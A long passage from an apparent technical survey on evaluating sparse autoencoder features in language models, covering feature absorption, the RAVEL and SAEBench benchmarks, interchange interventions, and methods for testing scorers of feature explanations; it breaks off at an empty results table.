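Only 64% of the latents have a stored explanation that contains the one word the latent responds to. Some of the other explanations may be reasonable paraphrases, which a search for the literal word would miss. Either way, the reference explanation for an anchor should come from the token ID, not from a database of automatic labels.

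### "Starts with S"

Anyone can use a word list to check whether a word starts with S, but finding a feature that is active on all such words is much harder.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, which looks like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, is 0.81. But it is inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, is active there instead. The paper calls this "feature absorption", and the Arabic feature's gaps at "al-" may be another case of it.

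They looked for absorption in four steps.

1. They gave the model prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", after a few solved examples, and recorded its activations on the word. For each letter they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates words with that letter from the rest. They kept 20% of the words for testing.
2. They found the main latent for each letter, the one that works best as a classifier by itself. They added further latents if each raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. In one SAE, for example, a latent for lowercase "l" and another for capital "L" together make up "starts with L".
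3. They collected the test words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the main latents were inactive. The model's activations contain the first letter of these words, so the gap is in the SAE's latents.
4. On those words, they estimated how much removing each latent would hurt the model's ability to name the letter. They counted a word as absorbed if one latent had by far the largest effect (at least 1.0 more than the next) and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction.

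The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

The model was getting the first letter of "short" from latent 1085, the "short" latent. This latent is only about a fifth as well aligned with the "starts with S" direction as the main latent, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it contributes a similar amount. Removing it had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. When the team first took the "starts with S" direction out of the latent, removing what was left had no significant effect.

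SAE training encourages this because it penalizes active latents and "short" always starts with S. Chanin and colleagues prove this in a simplified setting, and the following example uses some of their toy numbers. Suppose a broad feature is present in 25% of inputs and a narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. If both latents are active whenever their features are present, the average penalty is 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30. If the narrow latent also carries the broad direction, the broad latent can switch off on those inputs. The penalty then falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and the reconstruction is just as accurate.

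The team found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and no SAE's latents matched the probes. First-letter latents tended to have high specificity and low sensitivity in SAEs with few active latents per token, and the reverse in SAEs with many. The team chose their cutoffs by inspecting cases, though they report that a fairly wide range of values gives similar results. The measured absorption rate is probably an underestimate, since it ignores words where several latents share the absorption or the main latent is only weakened. The method also can't be used after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the first letter to the end of the prompt, so removing a latent on the word itself has little effect.

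### Later measurements of absorption

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of eight tests for SAEs, revised the measure to deal with these limits. They dropped the removal step and looked at how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction. If the main latents contribute $M$ on some word and other latents contribute $A$, the word's absorption score is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

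With $M = 2$ and $A = 6$, for example, the score is 0.75. The 2024 method would have counted this word as zero, because the main latents are still partly active. The new score works at every layer, but by default it sets no minimum for how well another latent must align with the probe or how much it must contribute, so small incidental contributions count along with clear cases like "short".

Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption gets worse as SAEs get larger, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time. So although a larger SAE usually has more latents that look easy to explain, it may be a worse place to look for first-letter anchors.

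Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) replaced single latents with small groups that switch on together in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. In GPT-2 small, the rate of full absorption, where all the main latents are inactive or nearly so, was 8.7%, against 21.4% for the best conventional SAE. In Mistral-7B, full absorption fell from 17.0% to 4.4%, and the average score, which includes partial absorption, fell from 66.1% to 25.9%. The conventional Mistral SAE's absorption rate is therefore 17% or 66%, depending on whether partial absorption is included.

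Their automatic explanation scores moved in the other direction, with 83.2% for the new method and 86.3–88.4% for the conventional SAEs. Dalili and Mahdavi scored the explanation of a whole group, which may cover several related values and be hard to describe in one phrase, but they measured first-letter absorption on the individual numbers inside the groups. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that explanation scores are insensitive to absorption.

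A low absorption rate does not guarantee a good anchor, either. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports that in some very sparse SAEs, the best latents for a letter, taken together, were active on only 9–70% of its words. No other latent had absorbed the rest. These SAEs had no latent for the letter, which a measure that counts only absorbed words would miss. *Tree SAE* (2026) requires an F1 score above 0.4 before it counts a latent as representing a first letter. That is a low threshold for an anchor, since a latent that was active on a quarter of all S-words and on nothing else would score exactly 0.4. Anyone choosing anchors should check sensitivity directly.

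### Position, next letters and meaningful words

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) studies latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B, and sorts them with automatic tests. Three of these tests use rules of the kind discussed here.

| Kind of latent | What the test measures | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation between the latent's direction and the distance from the last period, the last line break or the start of the text | Above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
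| Alphabet | First characters of the 100 tokens that the latent promotes most, or of the 100 it suppresses most | At least 90% the same |
| Meaningful word | How well the token's word class predicts whether the latent is active (AUC) | Above 0.75 |

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their cutoffs are arbitrary. They call them reasonable choices for illustration and don't expect the tests to be perfect. When a latent passed two tests, they assigned it to one category using a fixed order of priority. A different order would change the category sizes even if the latents stayed the same.

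The position test uses an exact token count, but a rank correlation of 0.4 means that position accounts for only 16% of the variation in ranks. The test also uses the model's activity along the latent's direction, including values too low to activate the latent, so a latent could pass even if its activations follow position less closely. Line breaks were a poor proxy for new paragraphs, and the paragraph latents didn't respond when the team added line breaks purely for formatting. As with the DNA feature, the latents seem to identify their target more accurately than the rule does.

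*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the same two position latents were the most frequently active in every SAE examined for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One is stronger later in the text and the other is stronger earlier. The third is a "first token" latent that is active on about 30% of tokens. In a 64-token passage that would be about 19 tokens, only one of which is the first, so "the first token" is a terrible explanation with a threshold of zero, with a specificity of about 5%. But the latent's activation is usually about 14.7 on the first token and much lower elsewhere, so the same explanation would be excellent with a threshold of 14.

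The cutoff for meaningful words is looser than it sounds. The team first tried narrower classes, such as verbs, but most of them predicted the latents poorly, so they combined nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs into one class. Because both the class and the latent's activity are yes-or-no here, the AUC equals balanced accuracy. For example, suppose a latent is active on 150 of 1,000 tokens, and 135 of those 150 (90%) are meaningful words. Of the 850 inactive tokens, 340 are also meaningful words and 510 (60%) are other words or punctuation. The AUC is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75, right at the cutoff, yet the latent is active on only 28% of meaningful words.

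The alphabet test uses the tokens that a latent makes more or less likely to come next, not the latent's activations. For one Gemma latent near the end of the model, 98 of the top 100 tokens begin with R. The alphabet neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for 18 of the 26 letters respond to the current token instead. A scorer given "words starting with R" as the explanation of the Gemma latent would therefore look for R in the wrong place. "The next word is likely to start with R" is closer, but the text can't fully confirm it, because the latent could correctly reflect the model's expectation of an R-word where the writer chose another word.

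### When a low score is correct

A word list can reliably confirm that "short" starts with S, but using it to predict whether latent 6510 is active on that word gives the wrong answer. Certainty about spelling is easy to mistake for certainty about activation, so a test of a scorer has to distinguish them.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 tokens start with S, and a latent is active on 75 tokens, including 71 of those 100. These numbers are invented, but they give an F1 score of 0.81, the same as latent 6510's. A scorer that applies "starts with S" perfectly will predict activity on all 100 S tokens. If the latent's activations are all equally strong, the simulation score will be 0.80. A score below 1 is correct here because the explanation is wrong about 33 tokens.

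A researcher can calculate the score that a perfect reading of the explanation would get by treating the word list's answers as a scorer's predictions. Here that score is 0.80. A real scorer that gets 0.65 has misapplied the explanation somewhere, and comparing its predictions with the list will show on which tokens. A scorer that gets 0.80 has probably read the explanation correctly. A score well above 0.80 is suspicious, because the scorer must have used information from outside the explanation, such as the layout of the test items.

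The score depends heavily on the metric. Balanced accuracy on the same 1,000 tokens would be 0.96, because nearly all the inactive tokens are easy to reject. A reader who makes no mistakes would lose only four points for using an explanation that is wrong about 29% of S-words.

Adding exceptions to the explanation, as in "starts with S, except 'short'", could produce a long list, because absorbed words follow no obvious pattern. The researcher would also have to find the exceptions in one sample and confirm them in another.

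Using the "short" latent as the anchor avoids that problem but leaves another, which matters only for claims about what the model uses the latent for. The explanation "the word 'short'" describes when latent 1085 is active, but the latent also gives the model the word's first letter, which comparing token IDs would not have revealed. Removing a single-token latent usually makes its token less likely, as Cho and colleagues found in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, but the size of the effect varies between models. For 96–98% of the latents in the SAEs for two Llama-based models, the token stayed within twice its previous rank among the model's candidates at that layer, which suggests that other latents made up for the loss. In Gemma 2 the figure was 62–71%.

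## Checking entity attributes with RAVEL

A researcher can check for Arabic script or a first letter by looking at the text. Checking whether a feature represents the country a city is in takes outside knowledge, because nobody can work out from the spelling of "Lyon" that it is in France. A table of facts fills that gap. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built the best-known collection of such tables. (The name is short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models.)

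RAVEL grades methods for finding features, not written explanations, but with some extra work it could supply anchors for testing a scorer. Unlike most of the checks described so far, it tests whether the model uses a feature rather than whether the feature tracks a property. Researchers change the feature and see whether the model's answers change in the right way.

### Entities, attributes and prompts

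RAVEL covers five types of entity. The table's last column gives the number that Huang and colleagues kept for their tests on Meta's Llama2-7B.

| Entity type | Attributes | Entities | Prompt templates | Entities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | Country, continent, language, latitude, longitude, time zone | 3,552 | 150 | 800 |
| Nobel laureate | Field, award year, birth year, country of birth, gender | 928 | 100 | 600 |
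| Verb | Definition, past tense, pronunciation, third-person singular | 986 | 60 | 600 |
| Physical object | Category, color, size, texture | 563 | 60 | 400 |
| Occupation | Duty, gender bias, industry, work location | 799 | 50 | 400 |

Most of the answers come from public sources, such as the Nobel Prize website and a database of city time zones. But "gender bias" is whether the model expects "he" or "she" after the name of an occupation, which isn't a fact about the world. The team checked only that the model was consistent across prompts. They judged job duties and definitions of verbs by hand. Cities and laureates are therefore better candidates for anchors.

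Some prompts stop just before an attribute of the entity, as in "Paris is in the continent of". Others, taken from Wikipedia, only mention the entity. Many of the attribute prompts start with solved examples, which can contain mistakes. One example gives Los Angeles's time zone as America/Santiago.

Huang and colleagues split the data in two ways, each with half for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. In the entity split, the test cities don't appear in training. In the context split, the cities are the same but the test prompts are new. Their linear probes on Llama2-7B's activations predicted a city's longitude with 100% accuracy in the context split and 13% in the entity split. For country, the figures were 100% and 78%. A probe can succeed in the context split by memorizing which activations belong to which city, so anyone looking for an anchor should rely on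 the entity split.

The team also kept only the entities and templates on which Llama2-7B was most accurate, since a method can't be expected to find a feature for a fact the model hasn't learned. The model answered 97.1% of the remaining city prompts correctly, and at least 94% of those for every other entity type. The remaining cities are probably the more famous ones, so the results may not hold for obscure towns.

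### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

Suppose a researcher has a candidate for the feature that represents a city's continent. The test works like this:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value on the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of". At the last token of "Paris", replace the feature's value with the one from Tokyo, and let the model finish the sentence. If it now answers "Asia" instead of "Europe", the feature affects the continent.
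3. Make the same replacement in "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French". If it changes to "Japanese", the feature carries the language as well.

This operation is called an interchange intervention. If the feature is a single direction $d$ of length 1, with value $a$ on each city, the new activations are

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{Paris}} + (a_{\text{Tokyo}} - a_{\text{Paris}})\,d$$

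If, for example, Paris had a value of 3 and Tokyo had −2, the researcher would subtract five units of $d$ and leave everything else about Paris unchanged. This is better than doubling the feature or setting it to zero because −2 is a value the model produces for Tokyo. An artificially large value could break the model in ways unrelated to the feature's meaning.

Huang and colleagues turned the two requirements into two scores:

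- Cause is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the other city's value.
- Iso, short for isolation, is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes.

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

The table shows why both are needed by comparing the ideal outcomes of a perfect continent feature and two strategies that require no understanding of the model. One strategy replaces nothing, and the other replaces all the activations on the last token of "Paris" with those from "Tokyo".

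| Prompt | Replace nothing | Replace everything | Replace a perfect continent feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Asia |
| Paris is in the country of | France | Japan | France |
| People in Paris speak | French | Japanese | French |
| Cause | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Iso | 1 | 0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Disentangle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Replacing all the activations changes the model's answer about the continent, but also its answers about country and language, because the activations contain everything the model has computed about Tokyo. Features between these extremes show the same trade-off. Huang and colleagues found that using more dimensions generally raised Cause and lowered Iso.

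A Disentangle score of 0.5 is therefore no better than doing nothing, which can score even higher if many of the test pairs share an attribute value. For example, Paris and Berlin are both in Europe, so a method that should change Paris's continent to Berlin's gets the Cause prompt right by doing nothing.

### The first results, on Llama2-7B

Huang and colleagues tested eight approaches in 2024, and the table shows scores for four of them, in percent. The first two score columns are averages over all five entity types, and the last two are for cities only, in the entity split. The paper doesn't break down the full-replacement score into Cause and Iso.

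| Method | Disentangle, entity split | Disentangle, context split | Cause, cities | Iso, cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replacement | 40.5 | 39.5 | – | – |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | 23.7 | 81.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | 73.0 | 51.3 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 57.1 | 89.8 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a group of directions by training on interchange interventions, with the other entity's value as the correct answer. The multi-task version, MDAS, also trains on prompts about the other attributes, where the correct answer is unchanged. MDAS is therefore trained on what Cause and Iso measure, while the SAE learns only to reconstruct activations, so MDAS is best treated as an estimate of what is possible.

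The SAE's average is about what a method would get by doing nothing, and the city scores suggest that its features did little more than that. When the team tried to change a city's language in the entity split, they succeeded 5% of the time, and the other attributes stayed the same 92% of the time. The Disentangle score for language is still 48%, which looks passable even though the features had little effect.

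Full replacement scored below its ideal of 50, so it must often have failed to change the target attribute, or damaged the answer altogether. One likely reason is that the team replaced activations only on the entity's last token, and when a name has several tokens, the earlier ones also hold information about the entity.

These results are old and come from a small SAE with 16,384 features, which the team trained on sentences from Wikipedia. They used a linear classifier to pick the SAE features for each attribute, but a feature that helps a classifier doesn't necessarily affect the model's answers.

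### Can SAEs beat single neurons?

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, replaced the classifier with a learned mask. For each feature, the mask selects the value from either the original city or the other one, and training adjusts the mask so that the model produces the desired answers. They tried to separate country from continent, using 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent GPT-2 small can correctly name.

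DAS scored about 95%, while single neurons and the best of the four SAEs each scored about 70%. Some of the SAEs failed before any features were swapped. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activations with one SAE's reconstruction of them, the model's accuracy on the cities fell to about 1%. A low RAVEL score can therefore mean that the SAE has lost a fact rather than mixed it with another.

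The 70% score probably overstates how well the neuron baseline works. To change the country at layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons. The country changed correctly 96% of the time, but the continent stayed the same only 46% of the time. To change the continent, the mask swapped only 12% of the neurons. The country stayed the same 97% of the time, but the continent was correct only 48% of the time. The mask seems to replace nearly everything in the first case and nearly nothing in the second, which would produce almost exactly these scores if a little under half of the pairs are on the same continent. The best SAE had nearly the same pattern.

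Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) used larger models and more cities in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. They tested three attributes, and half of the prompts asked about the attribute they were trying to change, so the accuracy weights Cause and Iso equally. The table gives each method's percent accuracy at its best layer.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B: continent | Country | Language | Llama 3.1 8B: continent | Country | Language |
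|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85 | 67 | 70 | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| Neurons with a mask | 71 | 65 | 58 | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| SAE with a mask | 72 | 56 | 59 | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Full replacement | 62 | 57 | 56 | 62 | 53 | 57 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons (here, single dimensions of the activations). For the country attribute on Gemma, using the SAE did slightly worse than replacing the whole activation vector. An existing SAE may therefore not have a "country" latent that can be used as is.

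Later methods have brought some improvement. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which one team made substantial gains with non-linear methods in the part that included RAVEL. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) groups activations into regions and describes each by its center and the variation around it. Using only the centers, the method scored 86% for continent, 64% for language and 59% for country. Continent is the easiest attribute for this method, as for every method in the table. RAVEL was still in use in November 2026, when *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) included it among its tests.

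### What a score of 0.7 is worth

The most common version of RAVEL for SAEs is now the one in SAEBench. Karvonen and colleagues use two entity types, cities and Nobel laureates. The attributes are country, continent and language for cities, and country of birth, field and gender for laureates. They train a mask on 7,000 examples, half for Cause and half for Iso, and test it on 3,000 others. MDAS combined with a mask scores 0.87, which is the target for SAEs.

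Recent SAEs score about 0.7. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, measured 0.706 for a public SAE with about 65,000 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.717 for an SAE on the same layer, with 0.698 for Cause and 0.736 for Iso. These scores aren't comparable with the 48.6% from 2024 because the model, the attributes and the way of choosing latents differ, and because SAEBench trains its mask on the same two goals it then measures.

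Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs did best in the usual range of 20 to 200 active latents per token, but that SAEs with more than 400 scored higher. They suspect that very sparse SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent. Whatever the reason, the SAEs that do best on RAVEL may not be the ones whose latents are easiest to describe.

Reducing absorption doesn't seem to help either. *C²R* (2026) introduces a training method that makes absorption less common, but the resulting SAEs score about the same on RAVEL as ordinary ones. That isn't surprising, because a mask can select a "cities in France" latent together with a "Paris" latent that has absorbed part of its function.

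Chanin repeated the evaluation five times on the same SAE, with different random seeds. The Disentangle score was stable, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the standard deviation for Cause was 0.019. Since Disentangle is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have fallen by almost as much as Cause rose. Each run seems to find a different balance between the two, and probably a somewhat different set of latents. This variation is fine for ranking SAEs, but someone who wants to use a particular latent as an anchor should run the mask several times and keep only the latents it selects every time.

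A stable score can still measure the wrong thing. For some benchmarks, Chanin could test for this using artificial activations whose true features are known. RAVEL can't be tested this way because it needs a real language model to answer the prompts.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs in which some parts stayed random or nearly random. If RAVEL gives higher scores to features that an SAE has learned, these SAEs should score much lower than fully trained ones.

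| SAE on Gemma 2 2B | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions stay close to their random starting values | up to 0.78 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random weights determine when each latent is active | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude from this that RAVEL can't distinguish learned features from random ones. The second row is their best evidence, but "close" understates how much its directions could change. They required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction, which still lets a direction of length 1 have a learned part of length 0.6. Scores are clearly lower in the two rows where something is completely fixed. Even so, random directions score 0.6, well above 0.5. Apparently, training a mask over more than 70,000 latents can produce a combination that partly works.

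So a good RAVEL score for a set of latents is weak evidence that any one of them represents the attribute. The obvious remedy is to compare a candidate to the best latents from an SAE whose directions are random, using the same mask.

### Country and language, latitude and longitude

RAVEL's table of facts reliably lists the country Paris is in and the language spoken there, but the model may not have a separate feature for each.

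Huang and colleagues found that a city's country was hard to separate from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. All five of their supervised methods had trouble with these pairs, even though the methods have different training goals. In the context split, MDAS, the best of them, could keep a change of language from affecting the other attributes 90% of the time, but then it succeeded in changing the language only 20% of the time. Language and continent could be separated.

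Averages make the problem look smaller than it is. A city has six attributes, so Iso for latitude is an average over the other five. A latitude feature that always changed the longitude but nothing else would have an Iso of 80%. For MDAS in the context split, the latitude feature's Iso was 88%, so it could have changed the longitude in up to 60% of cases, about as often as it changed the latitude itself (57%). Anyone choosing an anchor should check Iso separately for each of the other attributes.

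There are at least three possible explanations for such a pair.

The model may have only one feature, for the country, and compute the language from it a few layers later. Then changing the country ought to change the language, and an Iso of 1 would be a sign that something had gone wrong. A person who came to believe that Paris was in Japan would probably change their mind about the language too.

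Alternatively, there may be two features that these methods can't find. Huang and colleagues looked only at the last token of each name, and the five supervised methods all look for directions or single neurons. The general success of non-linear methods in the 2025 competition slightly supports this view. But a flexible enough method might create a separation that the model doesn't use, so any separation it finds would have to hold up on new kinds of prompt.

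Iso also depends on the layer. In Llama2-7B, Iso for the MDAS country feature rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. A pair of attributes that looks inseparable in an early layer may be separable in a later one.

In most random pairs of cities, country and language change together, so these pairs provide little evidence about which of the two a feature represents. A useful test would use pairs that differ in only one, such as Montreal and Toronto, which are in the same country but have different main languages, or Montreal and Lyon, which share a language but not a country. If swapping the "country" feature between Montreal and Toronto changes the model's answer about language, it isn't purely a country feature.

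For now, continent is a better choice for an anchor than country or language, and nobody should use latitude or longitude.

### Turning a RAVEL feature into an anchor

None of these RAVEL studies scored written explanations of the features they found. Karvonen and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues, and Chanin all ran both RAVEL and automatic explanation scoring on the same SAEs, but they scored explanations of randomly chosen latents, not of the latents selected with the mask for RAVEL. Scoring explanations of the mask-selected latents would be a small step, requiring roughly the following work.

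The researcher first needs a feature with one activation per token. The "features" in RAVEL are usually groups of directions or latents. Huang and colleagues tried groups of 32 to 2,048 directions for DAS and MDAS, and a mask can select many latents. Such a group has no simulation score because it has no single activation per token to predict.

A single latent is also more likely to represent one value, such as "cities in France", than the whole attribute "country", so the Cause test has to change. Replacing the latent's activation for Paris with its activation for Tokyo only switches the latent off, which gives the model no reason to answer "Japan". It is fairer to take prompts about cities outside France, set the latent to its activation for a French city, and count how often the model answers "France". The Iso test stays the same, so the model should still answer that people in Tokyo speak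 Japanese.

Passing this test shows that the model uses the latent, but the common scores measure how well the latent's activations track the attribute. The researcher therefore also has to run the model on ordinary text and compare the activations with the table of facts, which gives the latent's specificity and sensitivity. A latent for French cities could easily be inactive on "Paris" because of absorption, just as the "starts with S" latent was inactive on "short".

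Ordinary text is harder to check than RAVEL's prompts. The templates make clear that "Paris" is a city in France, but on a web page it could be Paris, Texas, or a person's name, so someone has to read a sample and remove such cases. Tokenization also causes problems. Llama2-7B splits "Paris" so that its last token is "is", and Huang and colleagues looked for the features at that token. A simulator could correctly identify cities in France and still assign the activation to the wrong token in the name, a problem that detection avoids.

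After finding a suitable latent, the researcher writes the reference explanation, "cities in France", and some near misses, such as "cities in Europe" and "French-speaking cities". The table of facts then shows which passages can distinguish these explanations.

| City | Cities in France | Cities in Europe | French-speaking cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Berlin | No | Yes | No |
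| Geneva | No | Yes | Yes |
| Montreal | No | No | Yes |
| Tokyo | No | No | No |

Suppose the test has ten passages about cities in France, which activate the latent, and ten about cities such as Tokyo and Berlin, which don't. A scorer that correctly applies either "cities in France" or the wrong explanation, "French-speaking cities", will get every passage right, for a balanced accuracy of 1. If five of the ten inactive passages are about Geneva and Montreal instead, the wrong explanation's balanced accuracy drops to (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. As with the "stop" feature, the researcher has to add such passages on purpose.

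The intervention helps choose the reference explanation, even though the scores don't measure how the model uses a latent. When nearly all the French-speaking cities in a sample are in France, activations alone can't show whether the latent represents the country or the language. If switching it on for Tokyo changes the model's answer for the country to "France" but not its answer for the language, "cities in France" is the better reference explanation.

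The scorer's factual errors also need to be filtered out. RAVEL removes facts that the model under study gets wrong, but the scorer is usually a different model and may get other facts wrong. If it places a small French town in Belgium, it will reject the passage even though it has interpreted the explanation correctly. The researcher can test the scorer on the country of every city in advance and drop the cities it gets wrong. Otherwise, the scores will reflect the scorer's errors in geography as well as its ability to interpret explanations.

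## Testing a scorer on features whose meaning is known

To test a scorer on anchors like those described so far, a researcher writes several explanations of each anchor, some right and some wrong, and checks whether the right ones get the highest scores. The result depends heavily on which wrong explanations are included. For a feature that responds to Arabic script, a scorer may rank "Arabic script" above "DNA" but fail to rank it above "non-Latin scripts".

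### The procedure

1. Choose anchors of several kinds, such as scripts, single tokens and cities in one country, and measure the specificity and sensitivity of each.
2. For each anchor, write the reference explanation, one that is too broad and one that is too narrow. The reference explanations of the other anchors can serve as unrelated ones.
3. Draw test passages for each anchor, including some on which its explanations disagree, and use the same passages for every explanation.
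4. Have the scorer score every pair of anchor and explanation.
5. Use the external checks to work out the score that a perfect reading of each explanation would get.
6. Count how often the reference explanation comes out on top. When it doesn't, note which kind of wrong explanation beat it.

For the Arabic feature, the explanations might look like this.

| Explanation | Kind | Text on which it is wrong |
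|---|---|---|
| Text in Arabic script | Reference | Only the feature's known gaps, such as "al-" |
| Text in a non-Latin script | Too broad | A Russian news report |
| Text in Farsi | Too narrow | An Egyptian news report |
| DNA sequences | Unrelated | Anything in Arabic script, and any DNA |

"Text in Arabic" would be a poor reference, because Bricken and colleagues found that the feature is also active on Farsi and Urdu, which use the same script. For the "Farsi" explanation, step 5 also requires text with language labels, because a table of Unicode blocks can't separate Farsi from Arabic.

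Scores for unrelated explanations provide a baseline. If "DNA sequences" gets a good score for the Arabic feature, the scorer is probably relying on something other than the explanation.

If two careful readers could disagree about what a reference covers, the test will count some reasonable readings as the scorer's mistakes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* quotes an ambiguous explanation by GPT-4, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", and raises the question of whether it covers question marks. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's 2023 collection contain the phrase "related to", which is just as vague.

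Using a model's explanation as the reference is riskier still. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a language-model judge compared a trained model's explanations of features with existing labels, which were also written by a language model. The researchers examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored zero. They attributed 43.5% of the zeros to bad labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that were active too rarely to provide much evidence. Only 27% were ordinary mistakes by the explaining model.

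### Ranking explanations and interpreting a single score

A scorer can be good for choosing between explanations of a feature but bad for deciding whether to believe a single explanation. Researchers choosing between explanations only need the scores to rank them correctly. Researchers deciding whether to believe an explanation with a score of 0.8 need to know how likely an explanation with that score is to be right.

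Suppose the right explanation of feature A scores 0.9 and a wrong one scores 0.6, while for feature B the scores are 0.5 and 0.2. The scorer ranks the explanations correctly for both features, but no single cutoff separates right from wrong, because any cutoff low enough to accept B's right explanation also accepts A's wrong one. This can happen even when the scorer makes no mistakes. In the earlier "starts with S" example, a perfect reading of the explanation scored only 0.80 because the latent didn't fully match the explanation.

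The probability also depends on how many explanations are wrong to begin with. Suppose a scorer gives at least 0.8 to 90% of right explanations and to 30% of wrong ones (the numbers are invented). If half of all explanations are right, then 75% of those that score at least 0.8 are right. If only one in ten is right, the figure drops to 25%. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{right} \mid \text{score})}{P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{score})} = \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{wrong})}$$

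A test on anchors can estimate the last ratio, which is 3 here. It can't estimate the ratio before it, because the researcher chose how many wrong explanations to write. Estimating that ratio requires evidence about how often the explainer is right on the features of interest. The ratio of 3 also holds only for a particular mix of mistakes, since a scorer may reject nearly all unrelated explanations but hardly any that are too broad.

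### A broad explanation of a rare concept

Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training data used by Bricken and colleagues, or 13 in every 10,000. An ideal Arabic feature would be active on exactly those 13. The explanation "text in a non-Latin script" covers those 13 and, in this example, another 13 tokens of Russian or Chinese. A narrower explanation covers only six of the Arabic tokens. The table shows what each explanation would score if the scorer applied it without error.

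| Explanation covers | Specificity | Sensitivity | Balanced accuracy | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 active tokens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The 13 and 13 others | 1 | 0.50 | 0.9993 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Six of the 13 | 0.46 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 |

Half of the tokens the broad explanation covers are inactive, but its balanced accuracy falls by less than 0.001. A perfect reader accepts all 13 active tokens and rejects 9,974 of the 9,987 inactive ones, so the 13 mistakes barely lower the score. F1 excludes correct rejections and correlation gives them little weight, so both fall a lot.

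Detection usually has this problem because it compares activating passages with random non-activating ones. EleutherAI's original version drew 20 non-activating examples per feature. If 0.13% of such passages are in another non-Latin script, a sample of 20 has about a 2.6% chance of including at least one. Without one, a perfect reader would give "Arabic script" and "non-Latin script" the same score. A researcher would need to draw about 770 random passages to expect one that distinguishes the two explanations.

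With an anchor, the researcher can use a rule to find such passages. The researcher could sample separately from Arabic script, other non-Latin scripts and everything else, then weight the results by how common each group is. This would give the broad explanation its correct F1 of 0.67, but the "everything else" group needs a large sample. If that sample contained only 20 tokens and the scorer wrongly accepted one, the weighting would count that error as about 500 tokens in the full text, and F1 would fall to about 0.05. For ranking explanations, it is simpler and safer to report the scorer's accuracy on each group separately.

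### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this kind of comparison into a general test of metrics. They note that nearly every method of scoring an explanation compares two lists of numbers, the feature's activation on each input and the concept's presence in each input. The labels for the concept can come from people, a dataset or a language model, and the metric is the formula that compares the lists. If the labels are known to be right, any failure must come from the metric.

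The missing-labels test takes the correct labels for a unit and changes each "present" to "absent" with a probability of one half. This imitates an explanation that is too narrow, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats, or one that names only one of a polysemantic feature's concepts. The extra-labels test marks random inputs as "present" until about twice as many have that label, which imitates an explanation that is too broad. In both tests, a good metric should give the altered labels a lower score than the correct ones.

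They rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the units for which the score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed if this happened for over 90% of units in both tests. They ran the tests on real units and on simulated ones that match their concept perfectly. The concepts were present in anywhere from about half of the inputs to one in 10,000. Five of the 18 metrics passed.

| Result | Metrics |
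|---|---|
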